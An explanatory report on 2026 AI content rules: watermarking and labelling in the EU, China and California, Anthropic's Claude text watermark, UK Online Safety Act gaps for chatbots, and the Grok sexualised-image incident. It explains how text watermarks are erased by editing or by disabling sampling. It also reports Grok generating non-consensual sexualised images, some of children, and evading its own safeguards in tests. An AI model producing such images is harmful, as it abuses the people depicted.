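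The most common standard for this is C2PA, which camera makers and photo editors also use. It makes metadata difficult to forge but does not prevent people from deleting it. Screenshots do not retain the metadata, and many programs discard it when they convert or save a file. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that the Code requires providers to forbid users from stripping metadata intentionally, but the absence of metadata still does not show where a file came from.

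A watermark is part of the content itself. In a simple method for images, a secret key divides the pixels into two equal groups. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the generator makes each pixel in the first group one level lighter and each pixel in the second group one level darker, which nobody can see. A detector with the key compares the average brightness of the two groups, which differs by about two levels in a marked picture and by almost nothing in an unmarked one. In a picture with a million pixels, a two-level difference would hardly ever occur by chance.

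Modern image watermarks use more elaborate patterns, often produced by neural networks, to survive cropping and compression. Bontcheva and colleagues require providers to make their marks as robust as is feasible against these changes and against screenshots, printing, scanning and deliberate attacks. They consider forensic detection, which looks for traces that AI leaves in unmarked content, too immature to meet the legal requirements.

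### Detecting a watermark in text

A text generator can hide a signal in its choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A language model normally uses random numbers to choose between such words, but a watermarking model uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they fit it.

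Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method selects words through a kind of knockout tournament. In a simplified version with one round, the model draws two candidates for the next word, each according to its usual probabilities. A formula scores each candidate 0 or 1 based on the key, the previous four words and the candidate itself. The model uses the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie.

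This does not make either word more common overall. Suppose the model normally chooses "overcast" 60% of the time and "grey" 40%. Two draws produce "overcast" twice in 36% of cases, "grey" twice in 16% and one of each in 48%. Each word wins half of the mixed pairs on average, so the model still chooses "overcast" 60% of the time (36% + 24%).

However, the winning words have unusually high scores. When the two candidates differ, the winner scores 0 only if both do, which happens a quarter of the time, so it scores 1 in 75% of cases. When both draws produce the same word, that word scores 1 only half the time. If the candidates differ at 40% of positions in a text, the share of words that score 1 is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%. In text from a person or another company's model, the share is about 50%.

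To test a 400-word passage, the detector scores each word 0 or 1 and counts the ones. Unmarked text has about 200 ones, with a standard deviation of 10, while marked text has about 240. Only about 1 in 25,000 unmarked passages would reach 240 by chance. The table shows how the evidence weakens in other cases.

| Marked passage | Expected ones | Average in unmarked text | Unmarked passages that score as high |
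|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words, unedited | 240 | 200 | About 1 in 25,000 |
| 200 words, unedited | 120 | 100 | About 1 in 350 |
| 50 words, unedited | 30 | 25 | About 1 in 10 |
| 400 words, 40 widely spaced words changed | 220 | 200 | About 1 in 40 |
| 400 words, every fifth word changed | 200 | 200 | About 1 in 2 |
| 400 words of factual text, candidates differ at 10% of positions | 210 | 200 | About 1 in 6 |

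Watermark detection fails on short passages because they contain too few word choices. If a university treated 30 or more ones in a 50-word answer as proof of AI use, it would wrongly accuse about 100 of every 1,000 students who had written their own answers.

Changing one word in a watermarked text spoils five scores, because each score depends on a word and the four before it. Forty widely spaced changes spoil 200 of the 400 scores, and changing every fifth word spoils them all. Ordinary editing usually leaves long stretches untouched, so Anthropic expects a watermark to survive light changes but not a complete rewrite.

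Factual text and code weaken the signal because they allow fewer choices. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, the only correct next word is "Mathematica". The real method runs many rounds for each word, which gives the detector more evidence than in the simplified example, but it has the same weaknesses. Bontcheva and colleagues allow providers to restrict their text detectors to vetted users, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can be misleading.

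### China's visible and hidden labels

Four Chinese agencies, led by the CAC, issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September. A national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect the same day and specifies what the labels must look like. It is mandatory, unlike the standard for testing chatbots.

The Measures call visible or audible labels "explicit" and machine-readable marks "implicit". A provider must add explicit labels if its service could confuse the public. This covers chatbots and writing tools that imitate people, voice cloning, face swapping and realistic virtual scenes. Under the standard, the characters in an image label must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side. A video label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio file can carry either a spoken notice or the rhythm of the letters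 "AI" in Morse code.

The implicit label is a metadata entry that states that AI made the content and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so a screenshot removes the whole implicit label. The EU's second layer is meant to survive this. China's reference number could also help officials trace an item to a user if the provider has kept the right records. The European Commission, by contrast, advises against processing information about the creator for marking.

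Chinese users can ask for a copy without a visible label. The provider may supply one if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. A film studio could request such a copy to avoid showing a label on screen, but the Measures have no lighter rules for art or satire.

If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-made, the platform must add a prominent notice for viewers. If the metadata contains no such entry but the user declares that AI made the content, the notice must say that it may be AI-generated. If the platform finds neither but detects signs of AI, the notice must describe the content as suspected AI output. Detection catches some files that have lost their hidden labels, but it could also wrongly flag a genuine photograph.

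The Measures also apply to private individuals. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label or supply tools for doing so. App stores have to check whether the apps they list generate content and how those apps label it. The Measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to other laws.

### Provider, platform and user

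California's AI Transparency Act regulates AI companies and large platforms. The state passed it in 2024 to take effect in January 2026, then postponed it to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. Providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. Fines are $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

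From 2027, large platforms will have to avoid stripping marks from the content they host, as far as this is technically feasible (Edwards, 2026, *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*). Edwards, a British professor of internet law, adds that the Act has no criminal penalties for individual developers of tools that remove marks.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
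| Provider | Tells people they are dealing with AI, marks text, images, audio and video, and offers a detector | Adds visible labels where the public could be confused, and metadata to files | Adds hidden disclosures to images, video and audio, and offers a free detector |
| Platform | Has no duty under Article 50 for other people's content | Checks files and labels them as confirmed, possible or suspected AI output | From 2027, shows users origin data and preserves it where feasible |
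| User | Labels deepfakes and some published text, but only when acting professionally | Declares AI content when posting it, and may not remove labels | Has no labelling duty |

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills the gap for the largest platforms. It requires them to assess and reduce serious risks to society, including risks to elections. Prominently marking deepfakes is one of the measures it lists, and the European Commission notes that this covers fakes made without AI. However, a platform can choose other measures, whereas a Chinese platform has to check for labels.

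China's approach therefore narrows the gap that the AI Act leaves when a candidate's supporter makes and posts a fake speech at home, because a Chinese platform would have to look for the hidden label and warn viewers. But the approach also requires platforms to examine everything people upload, and private individuals can break the law by posting without a declaration.

### Anthropic's watermark and its critics

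Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the AI Act. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic cites only the EU law. Barnes & Thornburg's summary also links the change to new rules in California, but California's Act as passed does not cover text.

The company has since extended the watermark to older models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, some of these models may not apply it reliably when a developer changes the settings that control the output's randomness. Anyone can check a file for C2PA metadata from Claude, but the text detector is still in private preview. It is open to some organisations, such as regulators, media outlets, researchers and educational bodies, and to some businesses that need it for their own compliance.

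Some users worried that the watermark would make Claude's writing worse. Anthropic reports that it found no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. Google DeepMind had earlier added its own watermark to some responses from its chatbot Gemini and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user, so the company could not use it to identify who wrote a text.

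The main complaint was about reputation. Edwards describes protests from small businesses and online communities, especially on Reddit, that feared a watermark would make their work look entirely machine-made. Fiction writers were particularly worried. The developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes the watermark. He said he objected to Anthropic's method and did not want to help fraudsters.

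Critics also argued that Anthropic had gone beyond the law, and on translation they have a point. The European Commission classes AI translation as exempt editing, yet Claude watermarks it because the model chooses every word. Proofreading is less of a problem, since a few corrections rarely involve enough word choices for a detector to find the watermark. Edwards replies that an exemption from the duty to mark does not forbid marking, and that if providers could mark only text written entirely by AI, the rule would lose most of its use, which is to alert readers that AI may have been involved. This answers the legal objection well, but it does little to help a translator whose client mistakes a watermark for evidence of ghostwriting.

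Edwards does share a broader doubt about labelling laws. Ordinary people will accept marks that companies add automatically, the unscrupulous will evade them, and people who object on principle will find services without them. Edwards compares this to the failure of laws that required senders to label spam. The worked example above supports the point, since changing one word in five can be enough to erase a simple watermark. Evasion is even easier with open-weight models, because the watermark depends on the software that picks each word, and someone who runs a downloaded model can usually switch it off.

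In reply, Edwards argues that most people do not use removal tools, so watermarks will probably keep working in ordinary consumer and business use. The Act requires only what is technically feasible, and Edwards does not think the existence of Meyer's tool puts Anthropic in breach. Using such a tool may also be risky, because a consumer authority or copyright lawyer could treat its use as evidence of dishonesty. Supplying one does not violate the AI Act, although it might breach Anthropic's terms of service. In China, Meyer's tool could well be illegal.

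This reply works if the aim is to make casual, unmarked use of AI less common, but it is much weaker if the aim is to stop organised deception, since a propagandist has every reason to remove the marks. The burden on honest users depends mostly on what other people infer from a watermark. Anthropic acknowledges that a detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Edwards worries that platforms may eventually treat a mark, or its absence, as a sign that content is deceptive or illegal, but cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 that found no major platform filtering content by watermark.

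### Whether labels change what people believe

The EU tested its labelling icons on users in several member states, and Bontcheva and colleagues report that people readily noticed all the designs. Versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer than those with the letters "AI" alone, so the final set includes "AI generated" and "AI modified". Under the Code, these labels are meant only to show where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy.

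Readers may still draw conclusions about trustworthiness from a label. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for their paper *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. People tended to assume that AI had written the article without any human help. Anthropic's critics fear much the same inference.

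Labels seem to have less effect when the content is a persuasive argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages in favour of various policies. Some people were told that an AI expert had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds. One possible reason is that a reader has to trust the source of a headline but can judge an argument directly.

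Video may be even harder to counteract. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many who received and believed a warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

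## The United Kingdom: which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The UK has no general duty to mark or label AI-generated content. Its main content rule for generative AI is the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which requires certain internet services to protect people from illegal material and children from harmful material. The Act covers a chatbot only if it has particular features, such as web search or a way to share content with other users. The provider of a chatbot without those features has no duties under the Act for that chatbot, even if it is just as dangerous.

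Parliament passed the Act less than a year after ChatGPT's release and designed it mainly for social media and search engines. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, expects it to be fully in force by mid-2027. Chatbots have spread much faster than the Act has been implemented. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, reports in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that two thirds of adults now use chatbots, as do eight in 10 children.

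### Which services the Act regulates

The Act's illegal content duties cover material that is already criminal under other laws, such as those on terrorism or fraud. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some material that is legal for adults, such as posts that promote eating disorders or encourage serious violence. British law has no equivalent of China's ban on harming the nation's image, so a chatbot's criticism of the government would not count as illegal content.

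The duties apply to three kinds of service. One is the user-to-user service, such as a social network, forum or dating app, where people may encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows sharing, even if nobody uses that function.

A search service is, or includes, a search engine, which lets people search more than one website or database.

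The Online Safety Act requires pornography providers, meaning those who publish or display pornography themselves, to use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it. The Act treats whoever makes a generative tool available on such a service as controlling what the tool produces, so a company can't easily argue that its users are responsible for the pornography its model generates.

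Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* explains that a service in more than one category has the duties of each. The Act covers foreign services if they have a significant number of UK users or target the UK market. It also covers a foreign user-to-user or search service if people can use it in the UK and there are reasonable grounds to think it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

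### Three chatbots

Ofcom considers a chatbot that searches the live web to be a search service. Such a chatbot might answer a question about a rash by looking up medical websites and patient forums and summarising what it finds. But Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the statutory definition of a search engine somewhat circular. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that relies on another company's search engine controls that engine enough to count as a search service. Even if it does, the duties concern content that the search engine presents in response to a search, so an answer the chatbot writes without searching may well fall outside them.

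A second chatbot lets users create characters and publish them in a library for others to talk to. This makes it a user-to-user service. A group chat or a way to share the chatbot's pictures with other users would also make it one. Ofcom set out this position in 2024, after users of one service made chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died. The Act treats content that a user makes with an automated tool as the user's own, so it covers the output of a character that a user has published.

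Winston Taylor argues, however, that output from the company's own characters is not user-generated content, the only kind a user-to-user service has to act on. If that is right, the Act could cover a conversation with a user-made character but not the same conversation with a company-made character in the same app.

The third chatbot is a companion app, such as Replika, in which each user talks privately to an AI. Users cannot see each other's conversations or share anything with each other, so the app is not a user-to-user service. Winston Taylor compares it to a game whose players never meet. The app also has no search engine. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) confirms that such a chatbot is outside the Act if it also cannot generate pornography. If it can, the Act requires the company to check users' ages, but not to deal with illegal content.

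Ofcom therefore could not use the Act against the third chatbot for helping a user plan a fraud. Because of the same gap, Ofcom investigated the social network X over Grok's sexualised images but not the company behind the standalone Grok app, as described by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. A video generator that delivers the fake speech by a candidate only to the person who requested it is also outside the Act, but if that person posts the clip on a social network, the network must treat it like any other post.

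Small changes to a product can affect whether the Act covers it. A share button could bring the companion app under the Act, and a search chatbot could fall outside it by relying only on its model's training. Companies therefore have some reason to omit web search, even though it often makes answers more accurate.

### What a covered service must do

The provider of a regulated service starts with a risk assessment of how likely users are to encounter each kind of illegal content and how the service's features affect that risk. The operator of the character library, for example, might find that some users publish characters that praise terrorist attacks or give instructions for fraud.

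It must then take proportionate measures to reduce the risks it finds. For "priority offences", which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and drug and weapons offences, a user-to-user service must take proactive steps to protect users. It might screen new characters before it publishes them, or use a classifier to check their answers. It must also remove any other illegal content it learns of, and give users a way to report content and complain. These illegal content duties have applied since March 2025.

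Ofcom's codes of practice set out measures that providers can take to comply. A provider may choose other measures, but following the codes is legally safer. In an open letter about generative AI, Ofcom highlighted measures such as naming a person who is accountable for compliance. The codes are still changing. *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), from DCMS, the department responsible for online safety, contains amendments that Ofcom submitted to ministers on 16 November.

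Winston Taylor considers takedown and complaints systems almost certainly insufficient for chatbots. By the time anyone complains about a chatbot's answer, its only reader has usually already seen it. Training the model and checking its answers before the user sees them are likely to do more good.

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The maximum is therefore £18 million for a company with £50 million of such revenue and £500 million for one with £5 billion. Ofcom can also ask a court to order other companies to withdraw their services from a provider or block access to it.

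### Judging intent when the author is a machine

These duties assume that a provider can recognise illegal content, which is difficult when an offence depends on someone's state of mind. Under section 192 of the Act, a provider must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. The provider makes this judgement from the information reasonably available to it, which depends partly on its size and capacity.

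Some offences cause providers little difficulty. For example, it is illegal to make, possess or distribute AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and a provider rarely needs to know why someone made one.

Encouraging suicide is harder to judge because the offence in English law requires an intention to encourage or assist suicide. A moderator can reasonably infer that intention when someone tells a depressed stranger online that she should kill herself. But if a chatbot writes the same sentence, a court is unlikely to find that the model intended anything, and its developer almost certainly did not want it to write that.

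Winston Taylor considers the problem unresolved. The Act confirms that a bot's output can amount to an offence, but the firm reads this as covering conduct but not state of mind. It suggests that intent may be easier to infer when a chatbot follows fixed rules than when an AI model produces less predictable answers.

Under section 192, when a bot makes the content, the provider must consider the state of mind of the person who can be assumed to control the bot, or of the person who actually controls it if the provider knows who that is. This works well for a fraudster who sets up an automated account to send scam messages, but badly for a general-purpose chatbot, which may give a harmful answer that neither the user nor the developer intended. If nobody has the necessary intent, the answer may not be illegal content, even if it does as much damage as a human's message.

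The duties to protect children mostly avoid this problem because they depend on how content affects children, not on its author's intent. They would therefore be easier to apply to chatbots, but Parliament's response to the gap in the Act focuses on illegal content.

### The power to amend the Act

On 16 February 2026, the government announced it would bring AI chatbot providers under the illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Two weeks later, it proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which had already completed its main stages in the House of Commons. The bill became law on 29 April. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) notes that the new law also created offences covering AI tools for making intimate images and child abuse images.

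Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The section itself places no duties on chatbots. For these purposes, the Secretary of State can amend any provision of the Online Safety Act except the definition of "harm".

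An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if this is only a small part of the service. The definition could include an online shop with a customer-service chatbot, though ministers may exempt particular types of service. It does not seem to include an open-weight model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer, because a model used this way is not an internet service.

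The regulations could give AI services the same illegal content duties as social networks and search engines, and give Ofcom similar powers to enforce them. They could also extend duties that now cover only priority offences to all illegal AI-generated content. They need not be limited to user-generated content, so they could cover characters created by a company as well as those created by its users. Ministers could also rewrite the Act's provisions on bots, which might let them address the problem of intent.

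### The argument over rewriting a statute by regulation

Lawyers call a power to change an Act of Parliament by regulation a Henry VIII power, after the king's use of proclamations. Each House of Parliament must approve regulations under section 248, but neither can amend them. In *Round 2* (2026), Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, accepted that such a power might be justified when technology changes quickly, but found the safeguards insufficient. He warned that ministers could use it to create new criminal offences and recommended ruling this out, but the final text does not do so.

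England and Fox (2026) objected in more detail in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, a briefing for the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament. They argued that Parliament had debated the original duties on social networks and search engines in detail, and that equivalent duties on AI providers deserved the same scrutiny. They also argued that future governments would inherit the power and might use it for purposes nobody had discussed. They added that courts can strike down regulations but not Acts, so legal challenges could delay the new rules.

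Some members of the House of Lords wanted Parliament to settle more of the policy itself. In a debate on 18 March, Baroness Kidron complained that the government's broad power was "not matched by substance" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). That day the Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. It offered a duty to report to Parliament on its progress by 31 December 2026, which the final Act contains. In the April debate, a critic in the Lords replied that a progress report "will protect absolutely no one today" (Parallel Parliament).

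The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) accepts the "Henry VIII nature" of the power. It mainly argues that chatbots work differently from social networks and search engines and may need their own duties, which ministers could not specify before consulting. The power lets ministers act after the consultation without waiting for another suitable bill. The government also says the power is limited and predictable because its purposes are fixed and the duties it lists resemble existing ones.

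The claim of predictability is only partly convincing. The purposes limit what ministers can do, but the list of duties does not because, as England and Fox point out, a power that "includes" certain provisions is not confined to them. On speed, they reply that Parliament can pass a short bill within weeks, or even days. Ministers have since taken more than seven months to open a consultation, so parliamentary procedure has not been the main cause of delay so far. However, ministers would have needed to do the same work before introducing a bill, which would then have had to compete for parliamentary time.

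Other experts were less alarmed. In an interview with Yan (2026) for *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, Elena Abrusci, a legal academic at Brunel University, said the approach was not dramatically new because ministers could already expand the Act's list of offences. The criminologist Elena Martellozzo said the amendments were tied to specific harms and were not necessarily a blank cheque.

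Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, told Yan that the power might be too narrow in another way. It had to concern illegal activity to fit into a crime bill, but chatbots can also contribute to addiction and mental health problems. Woods called the power "a partial solution". For example, a companion app that gives a teenager extreme dieting tips might break no criminal law and so fall outside the new duties. Another 2026 law lets ministers restrict children's access to internet services, which England and Fox note could include generative AI. Ministers might therefore be able to keep the teenager off the app, but that would not make its answers safer for people who still use it.

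### The December 2026 consultation

The government opened its consultation on how to use the power on 8 December 2026. It is asking how to close the gap in the law, not whether to, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals would create a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision, which could avoid some of the uncertainty over whether a chatbot counts as a search engine or a user-to-user service.

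DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the consultation covers image, video and audio generators and AI agents as well as chatbots. Providers would have to assess, and take steps to reduce, the risk that their services produce illegal content. The harms ministers have in mind include child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, fraud, terrorist content and the encouragement of suicide or self-harm. Companies that failed to comply would face the same maximum fines as other regulated services.

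The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Until they take effect, the companion app has no illegal content duties under the Act.

The government has also set up an AI Labelling Taskforce, chaired by Professor John Collomosse with Dr Milly Zimeta as vice chair. It will consider how online services present and label AI content, and what people need in order to know what they are seeing and what to trust. Its members come from the technology sector, the creative industries, online safety and civil society. The taskforce can only make recommendations, so for now foreign law may be the reason for many of the marks on AI content in the UK, as it is for Anthropic's text watermark.

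## The Grok images of January 2026 and the bans on sexual deepfakes

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which belongs to the same group as the social network X. People can use Grok in its own app or on X, where its account replies to users publicly. In late December 2025, X users began replying to other people's photographs and asking Grok to edit them to show the person undressed or in a bikini. The account posted the edited pictures under the originals. Most of the targets were women, and some were children.

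### What Grok produced and how X changed it

In an early study, the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model, used for the classification, labelled about 2% as appearing to be 18 or younger, according to an excerpt in Briefly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

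The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days and classed about 65% as sexualised. That implies a total of about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. The same method gave an estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and arrived at 1.8 million in nine days.

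*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as a minimum and as child sexual abuse material. Both descriptions overstate the evidence. The sample must have contained about 100 such images, so from sampling error alone the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear, which are not always illegal, and did not check whether the people shown had consented. Still, the scale is not in serious doubt, because sexualised images were a large share of Grok's output in all three counts.

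X at first treated the problem as one of user behaviour. It warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers, though the separate app stayed open to everyone.

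Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that on 14 January X announced stricter limits, including measures to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X also said it would stop Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. A country-by-country limit protects people poorly because it depends on where the user is. Someone in a country without such a law could still make such an image of a woman in Britain and send it to her colleagues.

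The new measures also worked poorly at first. Reuters journalists tested Grok with photographs of themselves and each other, and told it that the people shown had not consented. In the first round, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots declined the same kind of request, so the industry was clearly able to build such safeguards. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

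Some governments acted without waiting for X. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, then restored access within about a month. Simmons & Simmons report that India sent X a formal notice and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation.

### The British investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. As a social network, X has duties regarding illegal content under the Online Safety Act, so Ofcom is examining what X did to stop the pictures spreading. Simmons & Simmons note that when the investigation began, sharing an intimate deepfake of an adult was a crime but creating one was not yet.

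The standalone Grok app fell within the Act's gap for private chatbots, so Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it could consider only whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. On the same day the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation of X and xAI. Data protection law applies to anyone who processes personal data, including photographs of identifiable people, whether or not their service lets users share content.

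In February and March, Ofcom staff used test accounts to audit X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert. They found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and that X corrected it at once. On 14 October, Ofcom set aside the child-safety part of the case, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

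Ofcom's case against X is still open after nearly 11 months. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. It had not issued one by its October update, when it promised more news before the end of the year. Ofcom says the law sets a high bar for blocking a service and that blocking would affect freedom of expression. This helps explain why X stayed online in Britain while Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days.

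### The European investigation

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires X to assess and reduce serious risks, including the spread of illegal content, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Vergnolle studied the three annual risk assessment reports X has published and found that X did not assess Grok as a risk in any of them. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X offers Grok in three variants, and Vergnolle argues that X should have covered all of them because each is either part of X's service or a related system. Otherwise a platform could avoid the duty to assess a risky feature by giving it a separate name or placing it in a separate company.

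The Commission has not yet announced a decision. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the outcome as a test of the whole DSA, because if the Commission cannot act over sexual images of children, the clearest case of illegal content, it will struggle to act on disinformation or addictive design. The Commission is also under pressure from the US government to enforce the law less.

### The American response

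Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act, which was signed in May 2025 and makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. The ban also covers a "digital forgery", a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real image. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

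The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so these duties began only on 19 May 2026, and the women whose pictures Grok altered in January could not yet use them against X.

Even now the Act would cover only some of those pictures, because it applies to nudity and sexually explicit conduct and not to a picture of someone in a bikini. When the person pictured is an adult, it also punishes only publishing the image, not creating it. It is unclear who publishes an image when a user writes the prompt and a company's own account posts the result. X could say that no employee knew about the picture, and the user could say that Grok posted it.

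State officials moved faster than federal ones. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and two days later sent the company a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of these images. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general jointly called on xAI to do more to protect the public. Such letters give a company notice, which makes it harder to plead ignorance later, though they do not prove a violation. Private plaintiffs have also sued xAI. Vergnolle cites claims that the company trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and left out standard safeguards.

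### Banning an image, a tool or a failure to prevent

The laws that followed differ mainly in what they prohibit. Some punish people who make or share the images. Others punish anyone who builds or supplies software for making them, even if nobody can trace a particular picture. A third kind prohibits failing to prevent abuse, and applies to companies whose products have a lawful purpose but lack adequate safeguards.

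Britain extended its ban on images first. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so, even if nobody shares the image. The British definition of an intimate image is wider than the American one because it includes images of people covered only by underwear. Many of the images requested from Grok would meet that definition, though it is less clear whether a picture of someone in ordinary beachwear would.

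In April, the Crime and Policing Act added bans on AI tools designed to make fake intimate images. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes an offence of creating or distributing these "nudification" tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences.

Another offence concerns models built to make images of child sexual abuse. Offenders train an ordinary image model further on abuse images, or on photographs of a particular child, until it produces realistic results. They also sell these models to each other. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Existing law banned the images but did not cover the models. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who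 adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply such a model can now receive up to five years in prison.

American states have mostly acted against nudification services through civil law. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, partly under a general law against unfair business practices. A California law in force since January 2026 also applies to companies that keep these services running, such as payment processors and web hosts. If a company receives notice with evidence and does not stop serving them within 30 days, the law presumes that it is knowingly helping.

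The EU's new prohibition combines a ban on tools with a duty to prevent abuse. Since 2 December, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban also applies to systems already on the market.

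The law firm Cobalt explains that the test differs for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to make such material, or if the result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system has no built-in measures to prevent it. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the labelling rules.

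| Law | What it targets | Who can be liable | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Failure to limit illegal content | Platforms such as X | Duties began in March 2025 |
| Take It Down Act, criminal part (US) | Published images | Whoever knowingly publishes one | In force since May 2025 |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty (US) | Failure to remove | Platforms | In force since 19 May 2026 |
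| Creation offence (UK) | Images, even if private | Whoever makes or requests one | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Crime and Policing Act (UK) | Nudification tools and models built for child abuse images | Makers and suppliers, and for the child abuse models also anyone who has one | Became law on 29 April 2026 |
| AI Act prohibition (EU) | Tools, and failure to build in safeguards | Providers and professional users | In force since 2 December 2026 |

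The prohibition, like the AI Act's labelling duty, does not apply to a private person who makes a deepfake at home. A separate EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce and publish such images, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

### Whether Europe needed another ban

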